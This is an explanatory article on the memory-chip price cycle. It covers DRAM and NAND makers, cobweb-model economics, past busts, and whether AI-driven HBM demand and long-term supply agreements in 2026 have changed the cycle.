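# Has AI Demand Ended the Boom-and-Bust Cycle in Memory Chips?

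## Why have memory-chip prices always risen and crashed?

Memory chips hold the data that computers, phones and servers are using or storing for later. For decades their prices have followed what is called the memory cycle. A shortage raises prices, chipmakers build new factories, and the factories produce a glut that pushes prices down to the cost of production or below. Demand from artificial intelligence nearly doubled the price of ordinary memory in the first quarter of 2026, and some people in the industry now argue that the cycle has ended.

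### Kinds of memory, makers and prices

DRAM and NAND flash make up almost the whole memory-chip market. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a device's fast working memory, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. It stores each bit as a charge on a capacitor, with one transistor controlling access. NAND flash is slower but keeps its data without power, which suits it to solid-state drives and phone storage. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM. Makers stack several DRAM dies, the bare chips cut from a silicon wafer, and place the stack beside an AI processor so that data moves much faster than through an ordinary module. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM, including the DDR4 and DDR5 in computers and servers and the LPDDR in phones.

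Four companies earn 97% of DRAM revenue. The figures below cover sales under each maker's own brand in the second quarter of 2026. They come from the market researcher TrendForce, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

| Maker | Home | Revenue, 2Q26 | Share, 2Q26 | Share, 1Q26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | $61.0bn | 39.4% | 38.5% |
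| SK hynix | South Korea | $38.6bn | 24.9% | 28.8% |
| Micron | United States | $36.0bn | 23.3% | 22.4% |
| CXMT | China | $14.6bn | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| Nanya | Taiwan | $2.6bn | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Winbond | Taiwan | $1.0bn | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts Samsung's share slightly lower than TrendForce does, at 38%, and is within a percentage point of TrendForce's figures for SK hynix, Micron and CXMT. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron also make HBM and NAND flash. NAND alone brought the top five listed brands $68.87 billion in revenue in the same quarter, according to TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026).

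Most memory is sold at a contract price, which large buyers negotiate with the makers, traditionally every quarter. The spot price is the price for immediate delivery on the open market, usually of a small lot. Spot prices change daily, while contract prices change only when they are renegotiated, so the two can differ widely. Late in 2018, for example, the contract price of a common PC module was about 10% below the previous quarter's, while spot prices had already dropped 16% from their peak, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What's The Outlook for Memory?* Spot prices can also rise faster. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, observed that growth in the average price of all DRAM, including HBM, had been slowing since 2024, yet the spot price per bit began to soar in May 2025. This is partly because contract prices swing less for HBM than for conventional DRAM. I-Connect007's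 *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* gives this difference as a reason why SK hynix's average price rose more slowly than its rivals'.

Quarterly bargaining does not steady the market much. *Adversarial Relationship of the DRAM User and Producer Continues* (IC Insights, 2017) calls DRAM historically the most volatile of the major chip segments. During the 2016 glut, buyers pushed for the lowest price they could get, even if the maker lost money. A year later, the average price had more than doubled.

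### How a shortage turns into a glut

The cycle starts with memory being a standard product. An industry body, JEDEC, publishes the specifications, so one maker's module can replace another's. According to McKinsey's *Memory*, an article on the sector's results up to 2015, products differ mainly in price per gigabyte. As a result, no maker can charge much more than its rivals for long.

High fixed costs give chipmakers a reason to keep producing at a loss. A chip factory, or fab, using the most advanced process cost about $1.7 billion in 2001 and as much as $10 billion by the time McKinsey wrote. Once the fab is built, stopping production doesn't recover that money. Suppose a chip costs $2.00 to make, of which $1.20 is cash spent on materials, wages and power and $0.80 is its share of the building and tools. If the price drops to $1.50, the maker loses 50 cents on every chip it makes. If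 it stops production, it loses 80 cents for every chip it would have made. So it keeps the line running, as do its competitors, and prices can fall all the way to the cash cost before anyone has a financial reason to stop. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) describes this logic but adds that it has a limit, since makers use about 95% of their capacity in a strong boom and as little as 50% in the worst slumps.

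Memory makers also have to commit to a new factory years before it produces chips, and the market changes in the meantime. Samsung broke ground on its first line at Pyeongtaek in May 2015 and announced mass production in July 2017, which is fast for the industry. Silicon Almanac's *The memory cycle*, which collects such dates from the companies' own announcements, also quotes SK hynix saying in September 2022 that it was building a factory for an upturn it expected in 2025.

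One company expanding alone would not cause a glut, but high prices give all the makers the cash and a reason to build at the same time. A maker that holds back loses market share and is left with older equipment and higher costs per bit when prices fall. For many years, according to McKinsey, makers put market share ahead of profit, and some governments paid them to expand or kept them in business because they regarded memory as strategic.

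The boom of the early 1990s went through the full cycle. Windows raised the DRAM in a typical PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8. Few makers had invested during the slump of the late 1980s, so demand exceeded supply in 1993 and 1994, and the leaders' gross margins rose well above 50%. Japanese and Korean companies responded by building new fabs and adopting finer manufacturing processes. The industry announced roughly 50 fab projects in 1995 and 1996, and prices then fell by more than 60%. Patel and colleagues, who recount this history, find that earlier booms of this size peaked and began to decline within a year or two.

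Buyers make the swings worse by over-ordering during shortages. A PC maker that needs 100 units may order 200 from two suppliers in the hope of receiving half. During the pandemic shortage, computer makers, cloud companies and distributors placed years' worth of orders at once, and Patel and colleagues report that memory makers struggled to tell real demand from panic buying. When supply loosens, the extra orders stop and buyers use up their stocks.

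The slump leads to the next shortage because makers with no cash stop adding capacity. They cut investment sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, so there was too little DRAM when smartphones and cloud computing took off in the second half of 2009. That upturn was short. The contract price of one DDR3 product peaked at about $46.50 in the first half of 2010 and had fallen to about $25 by November.

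### The cobweb model

Economists described this pattern in farming long before anyone made a memory chip. In 1926, the agricultural economist Mordecai Ezekiel co-wrote a U.S. Department of Agriculture bulletin on the cycle in hog prices. When prices are high, farmers breed more pigs, which reach the market later and push the price down. In 1930, the economists Henry Schultz, Jan Tinbergen and Umberto Ricci worked out the mathematics, apparently independently. *The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) combined this work and sorted the possible outcomes into swings that repeat, grow or shrink. The name comes from the diagram, in which the path of prices winds like a web around the point where the supply and demand curves cross.

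In the model, buyers respond to the current price, but producers respond to the previous period's price because output takes a full period to change. Suppose demand is Q = 100 − 5P and supply is Q = 10 + 4 × last period's price. The market balances at a price of 10, with 50 units sold. If a shock pushes the price to 15, producers make 10 + 4 × 15 = 70 units in the next period, which buyers will take only at a price of 6. Producers then cut output to 34 units, which sell at 13.2. At that price they make 62.8 units, and the price drops to 7.44. Each gap from 10 is four-fifths of the one before it (5 above, 4 below, 3.2 above, 2.56 below), so the price settles towards 10.

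If producers react more strongly to price, the result is quite different:

| Supply | Price, starting from 15 | Swings |
|---|---|---|
| Q = 10 + 4 × last price | 15, 6, 13.2, 7.44 | shrink |
| Q = 5 × last price | 15, 5, 15, 5 | repeat |
| Q = −10 + 6 × last price | 15, 4, 17.2, 1.36 | grow |

All three markets have the same demand curve and balance point, and differ only in the slope of supply. If demand is Q = a − bP and supply is Q = c + d × last period's price, the gap between the price and its balance point is multiplied by −d/b each period. Because this factor is negative, the price alternates between above and below the balance point. The swings shrink when d is smaller than b, repeat when the two are equal and grow when d is larger. Poitras (2023) gives the same rule in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, a history of the theory. In memory, the cycle is therefore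 more severe when makers order more capacity for each dollar the price rises, and when buyers adjust their purchases less. Nobody has measured those two slopes precisely for DRAM. Patel and colleagues call the responsiveness of demand a subject of constant debate.

The swings cannot keep growing forever. After one more step in the third market, the formula would give a negative supply. The economist Norman Buchanan raised a related objection in 1939. He argued that losses in such a market must eventually exceed profits, so producers could not carry on. In farming, this was mainly an argument against the model, but some DRAM producers did go bankrupt.

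Ezekiel restricted the cobweb theorem to goods that meet three conditions: producers plan as if the current price will last and their own output will not affect it; output cannot change for at least one full period; and the supply on hand sets the price. Memory chips fit the second condition very well and the third roughly. They fit the first badly, because Samsung can hardly ignore the effect of its own new fab on prices.

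The simple version also leaves out several things that matter for memory, including inventory. Ludwig Lachmann pointed out in 1936 that inventories can soften price swings, because traders buy when goods are cheap and sell when they are scarce. Memory buyers have often done the opposite, stockpiling when prices were highest.

Another is foresight. In 1958 Marc Nerlove modeled producers as learning gradually from their errors. John Muth went further in 1961 and assumed that their forecasts were as good as the model's, in which case they would not keep overbuilding in the same way. SK hynix's remark about the upturn of 2025 suggests that memory makers do look past the current price. But foresight may not be enough, because a maker that expects a glut can still build if holding back alone would not prevent the glut and would mean losing market share.

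The third omission is technology. Makers get more memory from the same wafer by shrinking the circuits. Samsung's 1c process, for example, yields about 70% more bits per wafer than its 1a process from two generations earlier. Companies do not halt such transitions when demand weakens, so supply can keep growing well into a slump. Cost per bit has fallen through most of DRAM's history, so a falling price is not in itself a bust. Makers get into trouble when the price falls faster than the cost. By Patel and colleagues' figures, DRAM density gains have slowed from about a hundredfold per decade at their fastest to about a doubling over the past ten years. Prices therefore depend more on new fabs than they used to.

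The fourth is that fabs remain after prices fall. In the cobweb model, a low price shrinks supply in the next period, whereas in memory the capacity stays and demand has to grow to absorb it. Silicon Almanac built a small simulation with growing demand, lasting capacity and one temporary surge in orders. When new capacity arrived instantly, the price returned to within 10% of cost by the fifteenth quarter and stayed there. With a two-year build time, it was still swinging between 0.77 and 1.31 times cost in the simulation's last four years. The simulation is illustrative and not fitted to market data, but it isolates the effect the delay can have.

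### Four busts, 2007 to 2023

**2007–09.** Makers built up the capacity behind this glut before the financial crisis. Combined world capacity for DRAM and NAND rose from about 850,000 wafers a month in 2005 to about 2.1 million in 2008, according to figures McKinsey takes from the research house iSuppli. Prices started to fall sharply at the beginning of 2007, and the recession that began in autumn 2008 then reduced demand. iSuppli estimated that makers had been selling below their cash costs since the last quarter of 2007 and that their operating losses for 2008 were $7 billion. By the end of 2008 the price did not even cover materials, according to the price tracker DRAMeXchange (2009), and the German, Korean and Taiwanese governments were drawing up rescue plans. Makers eventually cut back from 1.25 million large wafers a month in the third quarter of 2008 to 920,000 in early 2009.

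Qimonda, a German company and the fifth-largest DRAM maker, did not last that long. In December 2008 its parent Infineon, the state of Saxony and a Portuguese bank agreed on a €325 million package, but they did not complete it in time. Qimonda filed for insolvency on 23 January 2009. Its statement, reproduced in Silicon Semiconductor's *Qimonda files for insolvency*, cited the "massive drop in prices in the DRAM industry" and its loss of access to financing. DRAMeXchange thought the failure might raise the price of a standard chip to between $1.20 and $1.50, which would only match the other makers' cash cost.

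Elpida, Japan's only remaining DRAM maker, survived the first slump with 30 billion yen of state aid, according to Associated Press' *Japanese chipmaker Elpida files for bankruptcy* (2012). It filed for protection from its creditors on 27 February 2012 with debts of 448 billion yen, about $5.6 billion. In the company's notice, published in StorageNewsletter's *Elpida Files for Bankruptcy* (2012), Elpida said the industry had invested heavily in 2006 and 2007 because it expected more PCs with more memory in each, and that supply then far exceeded demand. Elpida also named a record-high yen and the 2011 floods in Thailand, which disrupted hard-drive production and with it the PC business. Those two were bad luck, but years of low prices had already weakened the company. Micron, which would later buy Elpida, lost $1.03 billion in its 2012 financial year, according to the company results in TechPowerUp's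 *News Posts matching #Elpida*.

DRAM's average selling price rose 165% in two years to reach $6.79 in August 2018, according to IC Insights' *DRAM Market Braces For Slower Growth* (2018). Makers had responded by adding capacity and moving to finer manufacturing processes. Then cloud companies slowed their purchases while other customers drew down their inventories. DRAM sales fell 37.1% in 2019, according to Semiconductor Industry Association figures cited by Silicon Almanac. Gartner (2020) put the drop at 37.5% and attributed it to oversupply. Sales of all semiconductors fell 11.9% by Gartner's estimate.

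The pandemic boom had given way to a glut by the first quarter of 2023, when Hutcheson counted 31 weeks of memory inventory. Micron reported in *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023) that its revenue for the financial year had fallen by about half, from $30.76 billion to $15.54 billion, and that it had made a net loss of $5.83 billion. SK hynix (2024) announced an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won for 2023, after four losing quarters in a row, and a 27% fall in revenue. Micron said in *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND* (2023) that it was starting close to 30% fewer wafers for both types of chip.

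The 2023 slump is hard to explain by overbuilding alone. Patel and colleagues describe the makers' investment during the pandemic as cautious, with more effort going into upgrading existing fabs than into building new ones. If they are right, most of the damage came from buyers placing orders early or twice, which makers can't protect themselves against by building less.

### From twenty makers to six

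Busts also drove out makers with high costs. A maker with higher costs per bit than its rivals earns the least in a slump, so it cannot pay for the next generation of equipment, and its cost disadvantage grows. About 20 companies made DRAM on a significant scale in the mid-1990s. By May 2022 there were six, according to IC Insights figures in Silicon Almanac, and the three largest had taken 94% of sales in 2021.

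Few of the other companies that left the DRAM business simply closed. Jim Handy and Lane Mason of the research firm Objective Analysis, writing alongside Elpida's notice, grouped the exits by type. Some companies merged their DRAM businesses. Elpida combined those of NEC and Hitachi, and later added Mitsubishi's. Others sold theirs, usually to Micron, which bought the DRAM operations of Texas Instruments and Toshiba before it acquired Elpida in 2013. Companies such as Intel and Motorola converted their production lines to other products. As of 2012, Qimonda was the only DRAM maker that had ever gone into liquidation.

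When a maker fails but a rival takes over its fabs, production continues, so the bankruptcy does little to raise prices. For that reason, Handy and Mason did not expect Elpida's bankruptcy filing to relieve the oversupply. They also rejected the idea, already popular in 2012, that a market with only a few makers would have steady prices. They argued that DRAM would remain an undifferentiated product with heavy capital costs, and that a surplus would cause a price collapse "as long as there are two or more vendors". The slumps of 2019 and 2023, when three companies controlled the market, support their argument.

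The market has recently become slightly less concentrated. The top three companies had an 87.6% share in the second quarter of 2026, and CXMT's share had risen from 4% to 10% in a year, according to Counterpoint Research.

### Earlier announcements that the cycle was over

Cadence's *Is the latest DRAM bobsled run already coming to an end?* (2010) noted that someone seems to declare the memory cycle dead in every upturn. It reported that the memory analyst Jim Cantore had answered this claim at an industry conference by saying that fabs take too long to build for companies to match their spending to the market. When the article appeared in September 2010, Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) were already warning of oversupply, and DDR3 prices were falling.

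A few years later, McKinsey made a more careful case that the memory segment was "more stable". Memory makers' operating margins had averaged above 15% since the second quarter of 2013 and peaked at 25% in 2015. McKinsey attributed this to lasting changes: only three big DRAM makers, high barriers to newcomers, demand from phones and data centres as well as PCs, slower gains from shrinking circuits, and managers who cared more about profit than market share. But it also warned that DRAM might be heading for oversupply. By 2016 buyers had the upper hand again and Micron was reporting a net loss.

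In the next boom, people gave the same reasons with more confidence. In January 2017, *With supplies tight, memory chipmakers head into ultra-super-cycle* (Lee, 2017) reported an analyst's forecast of an "ultra-super-cycle", citing artificial intelligence and self-driving cars among the sources of demand. Early in 2018, the analysts in techpartner.news' *Falls in price of memory point to end of the chip boom* thought a sudden crash unlikely. Later that year, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in Bloomberg's *Micron CEO Touts End of Volatile Memory Cycle as Shares Surge* (2018) that data centres and AI had reduced the swings in demand and that technical difficulty was limiting supply, which together amounted to "a structural change". His colleague Sumit Sadana said in September that the industry would be far more stable than ever before because so few makers remained. *Is this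 time different for the DRAM market?* (De Maesschalck, 2018) reported that prediction alongside other analysts' view that DRAM was still a commodity and would continue to behave like one.

Sadana's forecast held for only weeks. Before the end of the year, Handy told Semiconductor Engineering that prices had begun to fall "right on schedule", and the 37% drop in sales followed. The three makers had added supply, despite the discipline the 2018 argument had assumed, and the cloud companies whose demand was supposed to steady the market were among the first to pause their buying.

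Despite that record, such a claim could still be right. Demand broadened after 2012, and no large DRAM maker has gone bankrupt since Elpida. But the industry already had fewer makers and a new source of demand in 2018, and they were not enough to end the cycle. In August 2026 Mehrotra, still head of Micron, said again that AI was breaking the pattern, according to Webull's *'No AI Without Memory'*, and this time he could also point to binding multi-year supply agreements.

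## What was argued in September 2026, and what would "broken" mean?

Mehrotra runs a company that profits from the boom. In September 2026, two publications that don't sell memory covered the same question within four days of each other, one for policymakers and one for people who build PCs.

### The two September arguments

On 17 September the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *Beyond the Memory Cycle* by Thomas Howell, a consultant to its Renewing American Innovation programme. Howell (2026) writes that AI is driving up demand for HBM, which is reshaping the memory market and causing shortages across industries. Howell argues that this raises new questions for the United States about supply-chain resilience, investment and the risk of future overcapacity. Despite the title, then, Howell still sees a glut as possible.

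The hardware outlet GamersNexus released a video on 21 September and republished it on 29 September as an article, *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026). Burke and colleagues acknowledge that memory makers have always had some agreements with major customers, but they think the scale and length are new. The agreements they describe last three to five years and commit 50–70% of output to between five and 16 buyers. Much of this is still only planned, and Micron's 16 agreements covered only 20% of its DRAM at the time. Memory promised to data centres is no longer available for phones and PCs, and the article cites JP Morgan's view that the agreements sharply reduce makers' flexibility to supply consumer goods. AI demand could then keep supply just tight enough to hold prices up for years. Burke and colleagues worry most that consumers would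 then lose "the future low point for prices".

Burke and colleagues also suggest that pushing people from owning computers to renting them "seems like the endgame". Amazon has said publicly that more users than ever will consider its cloud services because of the cost of owning hardware. Amazon gains from expensive hardware, but that is not evidence that anyone planned the shortage for this purpose.

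Howell attributes the shortage to AI demand and worries about buyers outside the AI industry, as do Burke and colleagues. They differ most over what might go wrong next. Howell worries about overcapacity, which would bring back the cheap memory that Burke and colleagues expect consumers to lose. They also differ in tone. Howell writes about resilience and investment, while Burke and colleagues say that everyone "is getting ripped-off" and cite a year of retail prices, over which a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit rose 363% on average.

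The GamersNexus article is less consistent about how far the change has gone. It says at different points that the cycle "may finally be broken", that the makers "have finally figured out how to suppress" it, and that they are "trying" to end it. The Korean newspapers it quotes also disagree. The Chosun Daily wrote that the agreements are turning a three-to-five-year boom-bust cycle into a business with demand secured in advance. The Korea Herald wrote only that the agreements could soften the cycle.

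The article's best evidence that a chipmaker intends to end the cycle comes from Samsung. On its latest earnings call, the company blamed past cycles on swings in demand for consumer products. It said it hoped that taking more long-term orders would "significantly enhance the stability and visibility" of its business. It plans to commit about 60–70% of its capacity to multi-year contracts and keep the rest for other customers.

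Samsung's account of the past omits the memory makers' own overbuilding. The cloud companies that paused their buying in 2018 are also the kind of customer that Samsung now counts on for stability. And Samsung was talking about its own business, which could earn a steady income without prices in shops staying high permanently.

### How other analysts see it

Hutcheson, the vice chair of the research firm TechInsights, considers memory "still fundamentally cyclical" but becoming less so, because most HBM is not a commodity. An AI chip designer, a memory maker and the foundry that manufactures the processor have to develop each HBM product together. A buyer therefore can't replace one maker's stack with another's as easily as a PC maker can switch between DDR5 modules. Some in the industry want to standardise HBM, but Hutcheson would be surprised if that happened, because makers would have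 to give up their advantage willingly. His argument is sound for HBM, but it gives no reason to expect steadier prices for DDR5 or LPDDR, which remain standard products.

Hutcheson's colleagues at TechInsights go further. The firm's *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* says long-term agreements may make DRAM less volatile, and reports growing expectations that makers' operating margins will settle above the averages of earlier cycles. Dan Kim, the firm's chief strategy officer, told a seminar at South Korea's National Assembly on 21 September that AI was changing the old boom-and-bust cycle. According to 박 (2026), *AI가 바꾼 공식* ("The formula AI has changed"), Kim expected the shortage to last much longer than a few quarters, partly because AI companies are beginning to make money, so their demand for memory won't collapse easily.

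Vellante (2026), in *Micron's memory boom*, argues that the undersupply is both temporary and structural. On the structural side, AI systems need more memory to keep expensive processors busy, and Micron's new take-or-pay agreements, under which customers pay for an agreed volume whether or not they take it, change who bears the risk. But Vellante also notes that Micron's DRAM prices rose by more than 60% in one quarter while the number of bits it shipped barely grew. Revenue growth that comes from price alone is typical of an ordinary shortage and can reverse just as quickly.

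The sceptics agree that this boom is unusual but still expect a bust. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, told Fortune (2026) that the boom looks like every other memory cycle, only bigger. The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* says that the cycle has "snapped", meaning that prices soared in 2025 and 2026, when they should have been falling, but it warns that the makers' new factories could flood the market just as AI demand disappoints. On this view, AI has made the swing wider and only postponed the bust. The outlet also disputes the optimism about AI profits, because AI developers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars of venture capital and still have to earn more than their computing costs.

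Price forecasters are also divided. Counterpoint Research wrote in September that the agreements make a gradual price decline unlikely for at least 18 months, but it also expected a sharper jump in supply than before and warned of double ordering. In late November, TrendForce predicted that prices would stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028, years earlier than the makers say (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*).

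Much of this disagreement is about whether long-term agreements can address the cause of the cycle. Patel and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, trace the cycle to the lag between demand and supply. That lag remains, since a new fab still takes at least three years. The agreements can give makers advance notice of what their largest customers will buy, which helps if those customers have forecast their needs correctly. If they have overestimated, the industry will still have built too much, and the contracts will only determine who pays for it.

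### Four things "broken" can mean

Deloitte asks whether this is a supercycle, with high demand and prices for many years, or a shorter boom followed by a bust. That leaves out a third possibility, a supercycle followed by a bust, and it doesn't separate how memory makers fare from how their customers do. People who call the cycle broken are making at least one of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

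| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The boom lasts longer | Prices stay high well beyond the length of earlier booms | Prices fall on the usual schedule |
| Price swings become smaller | Prices rise and fall less over a whole cycle than in earlier ones | A rise or fall as steep as those of the past |
| Makers avoid heavy losses in a downturn | Samsung, SK hynix and Micron stay profitable through a glut | Several quarters of large operating losses |
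| Consumers get no more cheap periods | Retail prices stay far above production cost even when memory is plentiful | Retail prices fall close to cost, or below it |

A longer boom is the easiest of the four to establish. The investor newsletter UncoverAlpha looked at three past cycles and found booms of four to seven quarters, followed by busts of four to eight. If the present boom began when spot prices took off in May 2025, it had lasted a little over six quarters by early December 2026, which is long but still within that range. If TrendForce is right and prices hold until 2028, it will have lasted more than ten. That would not mean the cycle had ended, because a long boom gives makers more time and money to add capacity, which could make the following glut worse.

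Price swings have not become smaller so far, so any claim that they are shrinking has to be about future ones. Conventional DRAM contract prices rose 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures cited by Silicon Almanac. That was much faster than the two-year climb that ended in 2018. There is some early support for smaller swings in future. *Memory price surge begins to cool as consumers hit affordability limit* (Uko, 2026) reported in July that long-term deals were capping the price of server DRAM.

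Steadier prices for large buyers can, however, make prices more volatile for everyone else. In the cobweb model's first example, demand is 100 − 5P, supply is 10 + 4 × last period's price, and 50 units sell at a price of 10. Suppose the buyers responsible for 60% of that demand commit to buying exactly 30 units at a fixed price. The remaining buyers' demand is 40 − 2P, and they share whatever makers produce beyond the 30. How much their price swings depends on how strongly makers still respond to the open-market price.

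| Share of demand under agreements | Extra units made when last period's price was 1 higher | Open-market price, starting from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12, 8.4, 11.28 |
| 60% | 4 | 12, 6, 18 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 12, 8.4, 11.28 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 12, 9.2, 10.32 |

If makers respond as strongly as before, each gap between the open-market price and the balance price is twice the last one, because a much smaller group of buyers has to absorb the same change in output. The agreements calm the open market only if makers cut their response by more than 60%, the share of demand that has left that market. They might do so if they plan new fabs around signed orders and ignore the spot price. The model is too simple to predict real prices, but it shows that a steadier server contract price is weak evidence about the rest of the market. A fair test has to track contract, spot and retail prices separately,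 through both a rise and a fall.

Prices could fall sharply without makers losing money, because profits in this boom are so high. The chip in the earlier example costs $2.00 to make. If it now sold for $8.00, a 60% fall, about as steep as the one in the mid-1990s, would bring the price to $3.20 and still leave a profit of $1.20. Customers would call that a crash, but the makers would report lower earnings rather than a loss, unlike in 2023.

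Nobody can test this claim until the market price drops below what large customers have agreed to pay. If they keep paying and the makers stay in profit, the claim will have passed the test, but if the customers renegotiate or default, it will look much weaker. For now, the terms of the agreements and the makers' cash offer some indication. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to generate about $300 billion in free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, some 65% more than in the whole previous decade. That money would help them survive a slump but wouldn't prevent one, and they could also spend it on new fabs, which can cause a slump by adding too much supply.

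The fourth claim is that consumers will get no more periods of low prices, which Burke and colleagues fear. Some large companies talk as if this were settled. An executive at the computer maker Lenovo said at a supercomputing conference in June that "it will never be like it was last year" (Killian, 2026, *Lenovo says the 'RAMageddon' is the new normal, outlines survival guide*). Lenovo has some interest in customers believing this, because it sells the computers whose prices have gone up. The market researcher IDC (2026) leaves open whether manufacturers can redesign affordable phones and PCs around permanently higher memory costs or whether those devices will cost more from now on.

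This claim is partly the reverse of the previous one. Some of the lowest memory prices, as in 2008 and 2023, came when makers were selling at a loss. If makers never have to do that again, consumers will lose the deepest discounts, but they could still get prices close to cost, which would be far below those of 2026. High retail prices during the shortage are therefore weak evidence about whether cheap periods will return. It would be more informative if a surplus of server memory did not reach the shops, perhaps because makers had stopped producing consumer modules or had cut output to protect their margins.

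Burke and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt that this will happen. The Chinese makers CXMT and YMTC sell consumer-grade memory and are expanding fast. Choi Jeong-dong, a senior vice president at TechInsights, told the seminar in Seoul that CXMT's added capacity would probably go mainly into DDR and LPDDR for now, which 박 reported could intensify price competition in those products. Consumers could then get cheap memory again even if every long-term agreement held, provided their governments let them buy Chinese chips.

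## Why does AI demand make ordinary memory scarce?

AI has made ordinary memory scarce in two ways. Phones and AI processors use different kinds of DRAM, but manufacturers make both on the same production lines (S&P Global, 2026), so every wafer used for HBM leaves one fewer for DDR5 or LPDDR. Data centres have also begun to buy ordinary DRAM and solid-state drives in very large quantities, and by the third quarter of 2026 this probably affected prices more than HBM did.

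### Why AI processors need HBM

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), an earlier SemiAnalysis report, explains that at each step the processor reads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory. It also reads the key-value (KV) cache, which stores the results of earlier work on the conversation. It then calculates the next token and adds an entry to the cache. The calculation is quick compared with the reading, so a processor with slow memory would be idle most of the time.

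Suppose a model has 160 gigabytes of weights and must read all of them to generate each token. Nvidia's GB200 generation reads from HBM at 8 terabytes per second, enough for 50 passes through the weights each second. An ordinary DDR5 module delivers about 51 gigabytes per second (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*), so with one such module each token would take more than three seconds. Operators can serve many users in one pass through the weights, but every conversation still has its own cache.

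Processors have also improved faster than memory. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, calculate that the computing speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read data, rose only 17-fold. Chip designers have responded with faster HBM and more stacks per processor. The table, based on Ma and Patterson's figures, gives the maximum for each generation.

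| | HBM2E | HBM3 | HBM3E | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | 461 | 819 | 1,254 | 2,048 |
| DRAM dies per stack | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Memory per stack (GB) | 24 | 24 | 48 | 64 |
| Nvidia processor | A100 | H100 | B100 | R100 |
| Stacks per processor | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

Adding more HBM to each processor has not satisfied demand so far. Patel and colleagues observe that developers soon fill any extra HBM with larger models and longer conversations. Nvidia's A100 had 80 gigabytes of HBM, and the planned Rubin Ultra is due to have 1,024.

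### How makers build a stack

HBM is fast mainly because it has so many connections. Each stack had 1,024 data pins up to HBM3E and has 2,048 in HBM4. An ordinary circuit board can't fit that many wires into the space, so the stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring. Room along the processor's edges is limited, so makers stack the memory chips vertically.

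Memory makers etch narrow holes through the silicon of DRAM wafers and fill them with metal. These through-silicon vias carry power and data between the layers of the finished stack. The makers then grind each wafer thin enough to expose the vias and add tiny metal bumps to both sides. Finally, they bond eight or 12 DRAM dies, sometimes more, on top of a base die, which connects the stack to the processor.

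A maker can switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM without building a new fab. It mostly needs more tools for the vias and bumps, and the rest of the line can stay as it is. According to Patel and colleagues, the via tools are the main bottleneck.

### Three times the wafers

The vias take up room that could otherwise hold memory cells. SK hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for one of its DDR4 chips, so HBM3 needs 1.85 times the area for the same amount of memory.

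Stacking adds further losses because one bad bond can ruin every die in the stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, a stack of eight dies on a base die has a 92% chance that all eight bonds succeed. With 12 dies, this falls to about 89%. Real losses are worse because small flaws that would be harmless in one layer can add up over several.

Larger dies and failed bonds together bring the ratio to only about 2.1. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from dies that fail before stacking, which Patel and colleagues consider a bigger problem than failures in packaging. If these dies explained the whole gap, an HBM wafer would have to lose about 30% more of its dies than an ordinary wafer to reach a ratio of three. This reconstruction is rough because the density figures compare HBM3 with DDR4, while the industry's ratio compares later HBM with DDR5.

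In December 2025, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the overall trade ratio between HBM and DDR5 at three to one, rising with each future generation. Micron again gave a figure of about three, specifically for HBM3E, at the chip-design conference Hot Chips in August 2026, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

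Micron has been less exact about HBM4. Its head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said in May 2026 that HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit of conventional DRAM, and that the ratio is still growing (Otto, 2026, *Micron*). One reason is that HBM4's extra connections make the die larger (TrendForce, 2025). A ratio of three is therefore a good estimate for HBM3E and a minimum for HBM4. Micron has an interest in attributing high prices to physical limits, but TechInsights also estimates that HBM costs roughly three times as much to make as conventional DRAM.

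One of the latest AI processor packages combines two GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, with eight 12-layer stacks of HBM4 memory. Memory makes up about 90% of the package's silicon, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026).

### Moving wafers between products

Suppose a fab processes 100 wafers, each of which yields one unit of conventional DRAM. If it moves 20 wafers to HBM, its conventional output drops from 100 units to 80. If each unit of HBM takes three wafers, those 20 wafers yield about 6.7 units, so the fab's total memory output falls by 13%. If each unit takes four wafers, they yield five units.

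The price of conventional DRAM can change by a much larger percentage than its output. Suppose buyers cut their purchases by only about 0.2% for each 1% rise in price. If that held at all prices, a 20% cut in supply would roughly triple the price.

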